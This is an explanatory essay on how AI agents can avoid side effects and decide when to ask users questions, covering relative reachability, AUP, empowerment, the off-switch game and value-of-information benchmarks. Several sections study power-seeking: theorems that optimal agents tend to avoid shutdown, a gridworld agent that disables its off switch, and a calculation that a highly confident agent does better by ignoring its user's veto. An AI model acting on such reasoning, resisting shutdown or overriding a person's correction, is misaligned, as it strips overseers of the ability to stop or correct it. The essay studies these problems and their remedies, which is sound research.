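The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues derives its measure from a simple assumption, which is that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do something else afterwards. The agent imagines that a second task will follow the current one, starting from whatever state it leaves behind. Each possible future task asks it to reach one particular state, and all are equally likely. When the agent finishes the current task, it receives a bonus:

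bonus(s) = β × average over future tasks i of γ^Nᵢ(s)

Here Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to complete task i from state s. A task that has become impossible adds nothing.

With this bonus alone, the agent steals the sushi, because every future task that involves sushi becomes impossible once a diner eats it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far and starts the future task at the same moment. The real agent gets credit only when both have finished, so Nᵢ(s) becomes the larger of the two step counts. The agent then gets no credit for keeping a task possible if the task would have become impossible had the agent done nothing.

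For the folder, let γ be 0.9 and let the three future tasks be to have the files in the folder, in the archive or gone. An agent that has archived the files needs at most one step for any of these, and so does the imaginary agent with its untouched folder. The larger of their two counts is one step for each task, so the bonus is 0.9β. An agent that has deleted the files can complete only the task of having them gone, so its bonus is 0.3β. Archiving scores higher than deleting when 0.6β is more than 4, which means β is above about 6.7.

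Krakovna and colleagues choose β without knowing the true objective by raising it as far as they can while the agent still completes its task. If leaving the folder alone is worth 0 and earns a bonus of 0.933β, the agent keeps clearing it until β reaches 180, so any value between 6.7 and 180 gives the right behaviour in this example.

Turner and colleagues showed in 2022 that this method is roughly a special case of the delayed specification game, with a belief that every possible end state is equally likely to be what the person wants. The designer doesn't have to write down a belief only because the method always uses this one. It therefore treats an end state with all the contracts shredded as just as likely to be wanted as one with all of them filed.

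### What the tests found

Krakovna and colleagues counted how often an agent in their gridworlds interfered with the sushi and how many side effects it caused in each episode. The last two columns come from puzzles in which the agent can trap boxes against walls while collecting coins.

| Agent | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
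| Bonus for reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no imaginary agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with imaginary agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Calculating the bonus exactly took too much memory with three boxes. A neural network could estimate the bonus in the larger puzzle, but the agent using this estimate still trapped one box per episode on average.

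These worlds are tiny. The *SafeLife* test suite has much larger ones, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the suite, called for further research before anyone applied relative reachability or AUP to large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then ran AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single random auxiliary function in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). The agent completed its tasks with modest overhead and avoided many of the side effects.

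All of these tests check for harms the designers had in mind when they built the environment. A 2022 experiment by Turner and colleagues came closer to the problem of an unknown objective. They let an agent act for ten steps, then revealed the true reward function and added up the reward it had earned before then and could earn afterwards. They compared an AUP agent with one that only maximised the stated reward, using 1,000 true reward functions that gave each state a random score between 0 and 1.

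In the world with the box, the AUP agent did better for 78 percent of the functions, with a median advantage of 10.27. In the other world, where the agent should avoid bumping into a person who paces back and forth, the AUP agent did better for 49 percent, with a median advantage of −0.03. Its mean advantage there was still slightly positive, at 1.22, because it occasionally won by a lot. Turner and colleagues say they don't know why the results differed in the second world.

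The advantages are modest, since an agent could earn up to about 250 under one of these functions. The test also favours AUP, because the true functions came from the same random distribution as the auxiliary ones. When the true function was the one the designers intended, which penalised the side effect by 2 per step, AUP's advantage was 472 and 495. When they reversed that function, making the side effect desirable, the AUP agent fell behind by only 2 and 20, so it lost little reward by keeping both possibilities open. The evidence for AUP is therefore strong where some objective heavily penalises an irreversible change, and close to nil in one of two worlds where objectives are arbitrary.

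*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the AUP penalty to language models, replacing its Q-values with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action. The system raises λ after each bad outcome and lowers it after each good one, so that the rate of bad outcomes settles at a target the user has chosen. On coding tasks, weak overseers restrained a stronger agent set up to misbehave, and violation rates closely matched the targets. This method addresses the problem of choosing λ, but it requires someone to recognise a bad outcome when it happens. The experiments also test whether overseers can restrain an agent, not whether the agent keeps options open for an objective that nobody has stated yet.

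### An agent with many options is hard to stop

All the measures so far are of what the agent can do. An agent that clears folders would have more options if it had administrator rights, private copies of every file and no off switch. The delayed specification game rewards the agent for its own POWER, so it could reward all three.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalize this worry in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward might end up switched off, running with the files archived, or running with the files deleted. There are six ways to assign three different scores to these end states, and being switched off scores highest in two of them. In the other four, the best policy avoids shutdown. If there were 99 end states in which the agent is running, shutdown would be best in only one in a hundred arrangements.

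The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes, where the smaller set fits inside the larger once some states are swapped. For any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its scores among the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Since shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, optimal policies tend to avoid it. A companion result shows that, for agents of any degree of patience, keeping options open tends both to be optimal and to increase POWER, but it requires a stricter symmetry that few environments have.

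The theorem assumes a finite, fully observable environment and an exactly optimal policy. Trained systems satisfy neither condition, although Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over. "Most" also gives every arrangement of the scores equal weight, but designers do not pick reward functions by shuffling scores. A designer who deliberately rewards an agent for accepting shutdown has chosen a reward function from the minority. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would gather resources at other people's expense. They also mention an environment in which gaining POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

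We can therefore infer little from the theorem about what any particular AI system will do. It does show that a designer cannot expect an agent to accept shutdown just because nobody told it to resist. In 2022, Turner and colleagues also cautioned that an agent should not always maximise its own POWER, because doing so could block correction.

AUP's penalty on gains is one defence. In one of the 2019 gridworlds, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off switch. Once shut down, it can earn no reward under any auxiliary function. Disabling the switch would let it earn more under all of them than doing nothing would, so AUP penalises that action heavily. Relative reachability and a version of AUP that penalised only losses both let the agent disable the switch.

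This defence is fragile. A version of AUP that looked only one step ahead also disabled the switch. The agent could do nothing for one step and still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it immediately seemed to gain only one step of reward instead of roughly 250. The version that left the switch alone had a perfect model of the environment and compared outcomes several steps ahead. A penalty on gains also discourages the agent from making improvements that people would welcome, as Krakovna and colleagues observed.

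### Protecting the person's options

A different response is to count the user's options. Researchers usually measure these with *empowerment*, the largest amount of information that someone's actions can carry about the state that follows. If the user can leave the files in the archive, restore them or delete them, her choice determines which of three outcomes occurs, and her empowerment over the folder is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. Once the agent has deleted the files, her empowerment over the folder is zero. The agent can calculate this without knowing which outcome she prefers.

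Turner and colleagues' paper on power-seeking cites earlier work on games in which a program shared the environment with a person. Programs that minimised the person's empowerment behaved like adversaries, while those that maximised it, as in Salge and Polani (2017) and Du and colleagues (2020), behaved helpfully.

The folder example shows several weaknesses of empowerment as an objective. Deleting always reduces the user's empowerment by 1.58 bits, so an agent that only maximised her empowerment would never delete anything, even when she had made it clear that she wanted the files gone. The designer therefore has to weigh empowerment against the task, which brings back the problem of choosing β. The measure also counts outcomes regardless of what they are. Krakovna and colleagues note that if an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, empowerment could stay the same. Likewise,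 an agent could destroy a contract and offset the loss by giving the user some trivial new choice. The figure is also 1.58 bits whether or not anyone has told the user that the archive exists.

It also matters whose empowerment the agent counts. Giving the user full control over a shared folder lets her delete the contract her colleague saved there.

### The off-switch game

The most important option here is the person's ability to stop the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent has an incentive to preserve that option. The agent is considering an action worth U to the person, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

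Suppose the person allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average over the agent's belief. Without waiting, the agent can choose only between acting and switching off, and the better of these is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring to the person is:

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

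This gain is never negative. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both 0 and the average of U. The gain is positive whenever the agent thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

In the folder example, suppose the action is deletion and a veto leaves the folder untouched, which has a value of 0. The agent again assigns a probability of 0.95 to the user not needing the files and 0.05 to the user needing them. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5 and deleting at once is worth 7.0, so the agent gains 2.5 by waiting. This gain equals the expected harm that a veto prevents, 0.05 × 50. If the agent could archive the files after a veto, which is worth 2 when the user needs them, waiting would be worth 9.6. The gain would then be 2.6, the same as the option value of archiving when the user is certain to reveal the truth.

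The agent leaves the switch alone because it learns something from a veto. If lightning switched it off with some fixed probability, waiting would yield only a fraction of 7.0, and the agent would do better to act at once. In the power-seeking theorem, the agent knows its reward function, so it learns nothing from shutdown, which is just another state it could end up in. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) confirms in a related model that an agent leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

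The gain from deferring shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If the agent assigns probability p to the files being unwanted, and deleting them looks worthwhile on average, the gain is 50 × (1 − p). This is 0.5 when p is 0.99 and 0.05 when p is 0.999. In the second case, a user who vetoes one wanted deletion in 200 cancels the gain, and the agent does better by ignoring her. A completely certain agent gains nothing by deferring even to a person who never makes a mistake, and it has no reason to defer to anyone else.

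Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error by assuming that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β now measures how error-prone she is. With β at 5, the user vetoes a wanted deletion 12 percent of the time and almost never allows a harmful one, and the gain from waiting for her falls from 2.5 to about 1.4. With β at 10, she vetoes 27 percent of wanted deletions and the gain is slightly negative, so the agent should delete the files without waiting. Acting without waiting can be right, as in their example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. But it also makes the agent's deference depend on its opinion of the person's judgement.

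In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, making the agent less certain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on five statistics. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the game to many steps. At each step, the agent either acts by itself or asks. It learns to ask because of how the designer assigns rewards, without any built-in uncertainty about what the person wants.

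In the original game, the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. An agent that can search the user's email for mentions of the contract has such a source. The game also leaves out the demand on the user's attention. If reading and answering the proposal reduced her utility by more than 2.5, the agent would serve her better by deleting the files without asking.

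## Which questions are worth asking?

Every question takes some of the user's time, so an agent needs to know what an answer could be worth before it asks. The *value of information* is how much more reward the agent can expect if it decides after hearing an answer rather than before, without subtracting the loss from asking. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the idea in a 1961 book on statistical decisions, and Ronald Howard developed it in a 1966 paper. By this measure, the agent should ask the question whose value most exceeds the loss from asking it, and act at once if no question's value exceeds that loss.

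Let V(b) be the expected reward of the best action under a belief b. A question may receive several answers, and each answer y would change the belief to b_y. Then:

value of a question = average over answers of V(b_y) − V(b)

Suppose the agent asks, "Do you still need anything in this folder?" and the user answers truthfully. The agent can then delete the files if she says no and archive them if she says yes, for an average value of 9.6. Without the answer, it would delete the files, for an expected value of 7.0. The question is therefore worth 2.6, the same as the option value of archiving when a correction is certain.

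All of this comes from a "yes", because only that answer would change what the agent does. The value of a complete answer always equals the expected regret of the action the agent would otherwise have taken.

After a "yes", the right comparison is between the new action and the old one under the new belief, which here means 2 against −50. In 2010 Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, warned against comparing the new action's value with what the agent expected before the answer. That comparison, 2 against 7.0, makes the agent look worse off, but the files were needed all along and the agent has only found out.

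### Why a free answer cannot hurt

The value of information is never negative if the answer is free and leaves the available actions unchanged. Let a be the action the agent would choose without asking, and let V(b) be the expected value of a under the agent's current belief b. After any answer, the agent can still choose a, so its best action is worth at least as much as a under the updated belief. The updated beliefs average to b, so the expected value of a, averaged over the possible answers, is still V(b). The agent therefore expects at least V(b) if it asks.

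*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions for a question to be worth asking. Asking must change only what the agent knows, and leave its available actions and their rewards the same. If the archive closes at five and the user replies at six, the agent has lost its safe action by waiting for her answer. The agent must also be willing to change its plan, since asking is no use if it will delete the files whatever she says.

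The proof may also fail for a language model because the model picks the best of a few candidate actions that it writes, rather than comparing all possible actions, and the candidates it writes after an answer may be poor. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give a bound on the resulting loss. The simplest form assumes that the agent writes K candidates independently and that each misses the best action with probability δ. The agent then loses at most D × δᴷ on average, where D is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. In the folder example, D is 60. If δ is 0.1, an agent that writes one candidate could lose as much as 6 on average, which is more than the question's value of 2.6. With two candidates, the bound falls to 0.6, so asking is certain to leave the agent better off on average.

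### The price when a correction may come anyway

The 2.6 is the most that the agent should pay for the answer if it would otherwise never learn the truth. Often it might. If it archives the files and has a chance q of a later correction, archiving is worth 5.8 + 3.8q. The most that a question is worth is then:

9.6 − max(7, 5.8 + 3.8q)

| Chance of a correction, q | Best result without asking | Most a question is worth |
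|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.00 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 7.70 | 1.90 |
| 0.8 | 8.84 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 9.60 | 0 |

A small chance of correction doesn't reduce the value of a question, because the agent would delete the files anyway and no correction could bring them back. The value starts to fall only when q, the chance of correction, reaches about 0.32 and archiving becomes the better plan. A better fallback is to archive the files for a month and then delete them unless someone objects. This is worth 7.0 + 2.6q if the delay does no harm, so at q = 0.5 a question is worth only 1.3 to an agent with this plan.

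An agent overestimates the value of a question when it ignores what it will learn without asking. Cohn and his co-authors measured this effect in a small decision problem in 2010. Their agent calculated that its best question was worth 0.0212. When the agent later learned one other randomly chosen fact without asking, the question added only 0.0164, and when it learned two, the question added 0.0121.

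Relying on corrections also takes less effort from the user than answering questions, because she has to correct the agent only when it has guessed wrong. If an answer and a correction each take effort c, asking is worth 9.6 − c. Archiving for a month and then deleting is worth 9.6 − 0.05c, provided that everyone who needs their files objects in time and the month of clutter does little harm.

This argument fails when the waiting action can do harm. In the earlier variant, there is a 0.05 probability that the folder holds confidential records, which archiving would spread to other machines. Archiving is then worth 6.6, less than deleting at once, even if the agent later learns the truth for certain. Asking first is still worth the full 2.6, however reliable the corrections are, because they would come too late to stop the records from spreading.

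### Information gain

Many systems instead choose questions by *information gain*, the expected fall in uncertainty from an answer, whether or not the answer changes any decision. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, the sum of −p × log₂ p over the candidates, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The agent's belief about the folder, at 0.95 to 0.05, has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, so asking whether the user needs the files can yield at most about 0.29 bits.

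Now suppose the agent is also unsure whether the user named the folder after a client or a project, and thinks both equally likely. Asking her would give the agent one bit of information, but the answer would be worth nothing because the agent would treat the files the same way in either case. An agent that maximises information gain would still ask about the name first.

Restricting the measure to uncertainty about the objective solves only part of the problem. The table shows what a complete answer to the deletion question is worth under different beliefs.

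| Probability that the files are unwanted | Information gain (bits) | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.929 | 0.37 | 3.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 2.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.52 |

Information gain is highest when the two objectives are equally likely. The answer is most valuable at a probability of 0.929, where deleting and archiving are equally good and the agent's choice is most likely to need changing to avoid a large loss. At 0.50 the agent would archive without asking, and at worst it would keep some rubbish.

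A question's value also depends on the stakes, which entropy doesn't measure. If deleting a needed file scored 0 instead of −50, the agent's uncertainty would still be 0.29 bits, but the question would be worth only 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.

An answer can be relevant to the objective and still be worthless if it wouldn't change what the agent does. Suppose the agent can ask a colleague whether she has opened the folder this month. She would say yes with probability 0.65 if the user needs the files and 0.5 if not. A "yes" lowers the probability that the files are unwanted from 0.95 to 0.936, which is still above the 0.929 threshold for deleting them, so the agent deletes them whatever she says.

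Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of value of information, in which the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth. Information gain suits an agent whose job is to know things, or one that can't yet tell what it will use the answer for. It also takes much less computation, because the agent doesn't have to plan what it would do after each answer.

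### The best question is about the choice itself

An agent that can phrase its own questions has far too many to compare. In *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, Cohn (2016) found that if the agent may ask any one question with at most k possible answers, there is always a best question that offers the user up to k courses of action and lets her pick one. The agent therefore only has to compare questions of this form.

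The confidential-records variant has three candidate objectives. Asking the user which one is true would yield 0.57 bits. Asking "Should I delete these or archive them?" would yield half as much, because two of the objectives give the same answer. Both questions are still worth 2.6, because the extra information is about why the user wants the files gone, which the agent doesn't need to know to delete them.

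The agent may not be able to ask the ideal question, perhaps because the courses of action are too complicated to describe. Cohn's method works out which choice the agent would like to put to the user, then finds the permitted question that comes closest to settling it. In his tests and proofs, this gave nearly the best value when the permitted questions were varied and at least some were valuable.

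### An early comparison

*Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) compared the two measures directly. Its agent doesn't know its operator's reward function but can ask what the operator would do in a given situation. One version of the agent chose the question with the highest value of information. The other asked about the situation in which it was least sure what the operator would do.

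The first test used a grid of 441 squares with two hidden spots, each of which either attracted or repelled the operator, giving 2,500 candidate reward functions. The value-based agent always did best with its first question, as the theory requires, and usually stayed ahead for the next four. When only the near future mattered, the uncertainty-based agent did no better than one that asked at random, because it was as likely to ask about distant squares as nearby ones. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the uncertainty-based agent was ahead after four and five questions, which shows that choosing the best single question each time doesn't always produce the best series.

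The second test was a driving simulation, in which computing time became the limit. Evaluating one question by its value took about 200 times as long as evaluating it by uncertainty. When the agent had less than about three seconds, it did better if it screened many questions by uncertainty than if it evaluated a few by value. A hybrid that used uncertainty to shortlist questions and value to choose among them matched or beat both methods at every time limit. The operators in both tests were programs that answered according to a reward function on the agent's list.

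### Value of information with a language model

These methods need a list of objectives and a formula for each reward, but a user's request to a chatbot includes neither. REVOIR ("rational enquiry via value-of-information reasoning"), which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published in September 2026, uses a language model to supply both. It needs no training and goes through three stages at each turn.

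The model first forms a belief about what the user means. It writes down several possible meanings (five in the main experiments), each as a sentence, and rates from 0 to 10 how well each one fits the conversation so far. The ratings then become probabilities.

Next it estimates the value of asking. The model writes five candidate questions. For each question and each possible meaning, it writes the answer that a user who meant that would give. It then updates the belief, drafts a new response, and scores that response against the possible meanings. The value of asking is the average score minus a penalty for the user's effort in reading the question and writing the answer.

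Finally, it estimates the value of acting now by drafting a response under its current belief and scoring it in the same way. If the user can correct the agent afterwards, the estimate also includes the value the agent could gain by trying again after a simulated correction, minus a penalty for that correction. If asking has the higher value, the agent asks; otherwise it acts.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" to mean the whole expected reward after an answer, rather than the gain over acting now. Both definitions lead to the same decisions.

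The first test of REVOIR used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. One question is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The answer is Edmund Gwenn for the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough for the 1994 remake. A separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, played a user who had one meaning in mind, and it also scored the final answer from 0 to 1. Messages over a word limit incurred a penalty. In one version of the test, the agent's answer ended the conversation, while in the other, the user could correct an answer that missed the intended meaning, up to five times.

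These results are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. "Information gain" is REVOIR using the reduction in uncertainty instead of the reward. "Uncertainty threshold" asks questions until its belief is concentrated enough. ReAct is a common method for prompting agents in which the model writes a line of reasoning, then either asks a question or answers.

| Method | Questions, if the answer is final | Score | Questions + corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
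|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, tightest word limit | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 + 1.3 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, loosest word limit | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 + 1.3 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, tightest limit | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 + 1.4 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, loosest limit | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 + 1.7 | 0.556 |
| Uncertainty threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.568 |
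| ReAct, vote among 20 attempts | 5.6 | 0.564 | 6.5 + 0.7 | 0.552 |

The differences in score are small, even on a scale where a model that has seen the right answer and paraphrases it gets only 0.619. The number of questions differs much more. When the answer was final, the information-gain version asked up to nine questions and still scored lower than REVOIR did with five or six, because it kept reducing uncertainty after its answers had stopped improving.

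Without a penalty for asking questions, REVOIR scored lower than the vote among 20 attempts, which used over three times as much computation. REVOIR scored higher once each question took more than 0.008 of a point off the agent's score. It used at least four times as much text as plain ReAct. With two stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR scored higher than every version of ReAct when the answer was final. Information gain and the uncertainty threshold came close to REVOIR's score, but on GPT-5.4-mini they asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR did.

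### What changes when the user can correct the agent

Once users could make corrections, REVOIR asked about half as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say it was the only method for which the total number of questions and corrections fell. This is true at six of their seven word limits. At the tightest limit, REVOIR's total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. The other methods' totals generally rose by more.

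This matches the folder example, where a question is less worth asking if a mistake is likely to be corrected. But corrections are more dependable in the benchmark than in life. REVOIR sets the chance of a correction equal to the chance that its leading guess is wrong, so it assumes that a user who gets a wrong answer always says so. The simulated user nearly always does. When nine people judged a sample of the conversations, they agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have rejected only 8 of the 18 answers that it had rejected. Real users would let more wrong answers pass. Replacing a wrong answer about a film also takes only the user's time, so the mistake is more like archiving a folder than deleting one.

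### More reasoning, fewer questions

More time to think doesn't seem to help a model work out when to ask questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran the ReAct agent on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the second-lowest level, it asked very few questions, and its scores rose little and unevenly. They saw similar trends with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They think the models used the extra reasoning to improve the answer rather than to check whether they had understood the request, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation directly.

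When Gemini was allowed to reason but not to ask questions, it dealt with the ambiguity by listing the actor from every version of the film. Such answers outscored every method that asked questions. The judge did not penalize long answers if they covered the user's meaning. Covering every interpretation works when the output is text that the user can skim. It doesn't work when an agent has to clear a folder, because the agent can't both delete the files and keep them.

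### Cooking for someone with unknown preferences

The second benchmark, ADAPT, is closer to the situation of an agent that acts. The agent prepares breakfast in a text simulation of a kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the agent satisfies. REVOIR asked all its questions before it began to cook, although the benchmark allows questions midway, so the results don't show when in a task an agent should ask. All the agents used Llama-3.1-70B.

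| Agent, tested on new users | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, belief over whole sets of preferences | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate belief for each preference | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| The same, with other users' preferences as examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
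| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The best version asked two questions and satisfied 13 percentage points more of the preferences than a model trained for the task, which asked nearly five times as many questions. Its lead was 15 points for users whose preferences were already among the examples, but in that case the examples gave it the right answers.

The table also shows that the rule for asking was not the main source of the gain. All three versions of REVOIR compare the value of asking with the value of acting, and each asks roughly two questions. Yet the version that weighed complete sets of preferences did no better than ReAct. Tracking each preference separately added over 16 points, presumably because the model could ask about one doubtful preference at a time and keep what it learned. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not run their information-gain version in the kitchen, so this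 benchmark doesn't compare the two measures.

### Stakes, and errors in the estimates

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) tests a simpler version of the same idea. Its agent works from a fixed list of possibilities. A language model gives each one a probability, predicts how a user would answer a yes/no or multiple-choice question in each case, and re-estimates the probabilities after each possible answer. The agent asks the best question if its value exceeds a fixed penalty for asking, and otherwise commits without asking.

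The experiments covered four domains. The agent guessed an animal from a list of 100, diagnosed one of 15 diseases using real consultations, picked the flight a traveller would prefer, and shopped based on requests with some details removed. A correct diagnosis was worth 10 and a correct animal guess was worth 1, but the penalty for asking a question was the same in both.

Dong and colleagues compared their value-based agent with one that stops when it is 90 percent confident, with a penalty of 0.05 for each question. In one medical game, the confidence-based agent stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. Another question was still worth 0.70 at that point, so the value-based agent continued to a thirteenth and correctly diagnosed constipation. In one animal-guessing game, the value-based agent stopped after eight questions at 55 percent confidence and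 correctly guessed an alpaca. The confidence-based agent asked seventeen questions and gave the same answer.

Dong and colleagues' value-based agent did not always get the highest combined score across the two guessing games, which counts ten animal games for each diagnosis. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold, but an agent that kept asking up to a fixed limit of 20 questions scored 14.40. When questions cost 0.05, the value-based agent scored highest, with 9.07 against 8.30 for the best fixed number of questions.

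Dong and colleagues say that their value-based method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but their tables show a simpler method ahead in five. The gap is slight in three of these and larger in the other two, both of which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a penalty of 0.10 per question, the value-based method scored 1.38, compared with 2.28 for a simpler method. When the penalty was 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0.

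An agent with correct beliefs should not, on average, do worse by this rule than by never asking, because it asks only when it expects the benefit of the answer to exceed the penalty for asking. Unless the −0.96 is due to chance, the model must have overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found its stated probabilities fairly accurate for animals and less so for diseases. Overestimating the value of an answer does more harm as the penalty for asking grows.

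### Looking only one question ahead

An agent with perfect estimates can still ask too few questions. REVOIR and the agent from Dong and colleagues both value a question as if the agent had to act right after hearing the answer. This keeps the calculation short, but it misses questions that are useful only in combination.

Suppose an agent can merge two folders. Each folder independently holds either work files or private files, with equal probability. Merging is worth 1 if both hold the same kind and −1 if they don't, and leaving them alone is worth 0. With no information, merging is worth 0 on average. If the agent learns that the first folder holds work files, the second still has an even chance of matching it, so merging is still worth 0. By the formula, asking about either folder alone is therefore worth nothing. But if the agent knows both answers, it can merge only when the folders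 match, which is worth 0.5 on average.

Asking both questions is worthwhile as long as the penalty for each is below 0.25. An agent that looks only one question ahead won't ask the first, so it never reaches the point where the second is worth 0.5. Removing the penalty doesn't help, since both methods ask only when the net gain is above zero. An agent that maximised information gain about what each folder holds would do better. Each answer gives it one bit, so it would ask both questions without considering how the answers would be useful.

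An agent with weak evidence about a single fact can also fall into this trap. The answer from the colleague who may have opened the user's folder could not change the agent's decision by itself. But if she and a second colleague both say yes, and their answers are independent and equally informative, the probability of "unwanted" falls to 0.918 and the agent should archive. The two answers together are worth about 0.15, although each is worth nothing alone. If the agent asks the second colleague only when the first has said yes, the plan is worthwhile as long as the burden of each question is less than about 0.10.

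Looking further ahead quickly takes much more computation. With five questions and five possible meanings, REVOIR simulates 25 exchanges per turn. Looking two questions ahead would take 625. Cohn and his co-authors noted in 2010 that an agent could instead treat a pair of questions as one, but it would then have to choose the second before hearing the answer to the first. The easiest remedy is often to ask about the choice itself. Asking "Should I merge these?" is worth 0.5 immediately, if someone knows what is in both folders.

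How much an agent loses by looking only one question ahead depends on the problem. In the 2010 experiments, Cohn and colleagues let the agent ask two questions, choosing each as if it were the last, and compared the result with the best fixed pair of questions chosen with hindsight. Across four small test problems, the agent's results ranged from 6 percent below that pair's to 8 percent above. The agent could do better than the fixed pair because it chose its second question after hearing the first answer. The best plan would both look ahead and adapt, but Cohn and colleagues could not compute it even for a grid of nine squares.

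## At what point in a task should the agent ask?

Most jobs have many steps, and the agent can ask before any of them. Suppose the user's folder holds ten subfolders, each accounting for a tenth of the rewards, and one answer from her tells the agent what she wants for all of them. Before removing anything, the agent takes five preparatory steps, such as listing the files, looking for copies elsewhere and writing her a summary, which she wants done whatever her answer is.

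Waiting can make the question unnecessary. Suppose the agent has a 40 percent chance of finding the answer during the preparation, and answering a question takes the user effort worth 1. If the agent asks at the start, the result is worth 9.6 − 1 = 8.6. If it waits until after the fifth step and asks only if it is still unsure, the result is worth 9.6 − 0.6 = 9.0 on average.

Once the agent starts deleting, each deletion makes the user's answer less valuable. After three subfolders are gone, the answer can help with only seven, so it is worth 1.82 instead of 2.6. After seven, it is worth 0.78, less than the user's effort, so the agent should no longer ask. The agent has built up *commitment*, the share of the work done so far that a later answer can no longer correct. In this example, the best time to ask is just before the first deletion.

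An agent can get some evidence without asking, from how people have already arranged things. Rohin Shah's doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, studies a robot that sees only how a person has left a room. Since she has been acting there for some time, the room already reflects what she wants. Shah finds this evidence especially good for learning what not to change, which people tend to leave out of their instructions. If a user has carefully dated and sorted the files in a subfolder, for example, she probably cares about them. But an agent that relied on this evidence alone would never clear any folder, because it would conclude that the user wanted everything as it was. Shah therefore combines it with other information about the person's preferences.

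### Making the crust before choosing the filling

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) gives an example of an agent asking partway through a task. A robot has to bake a pie for a person who is out of the kitchen, and it doesn't know which filling she prefers. Every pie needs a crust, so the robot makes the crust first. When she comes back, it asks about the filling and then finishes the pie.

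In another of their kitchen examples, the person wants an apple pie, but the apples may have worms. If they do, the robot has to throw them away, and it doesn't know whether she would want them in the compost or the trash. It looks at the apples first and asks about the bins only if it finds worms. If one batch in five has worms, the robot doesn't need to ask her four times out of five.

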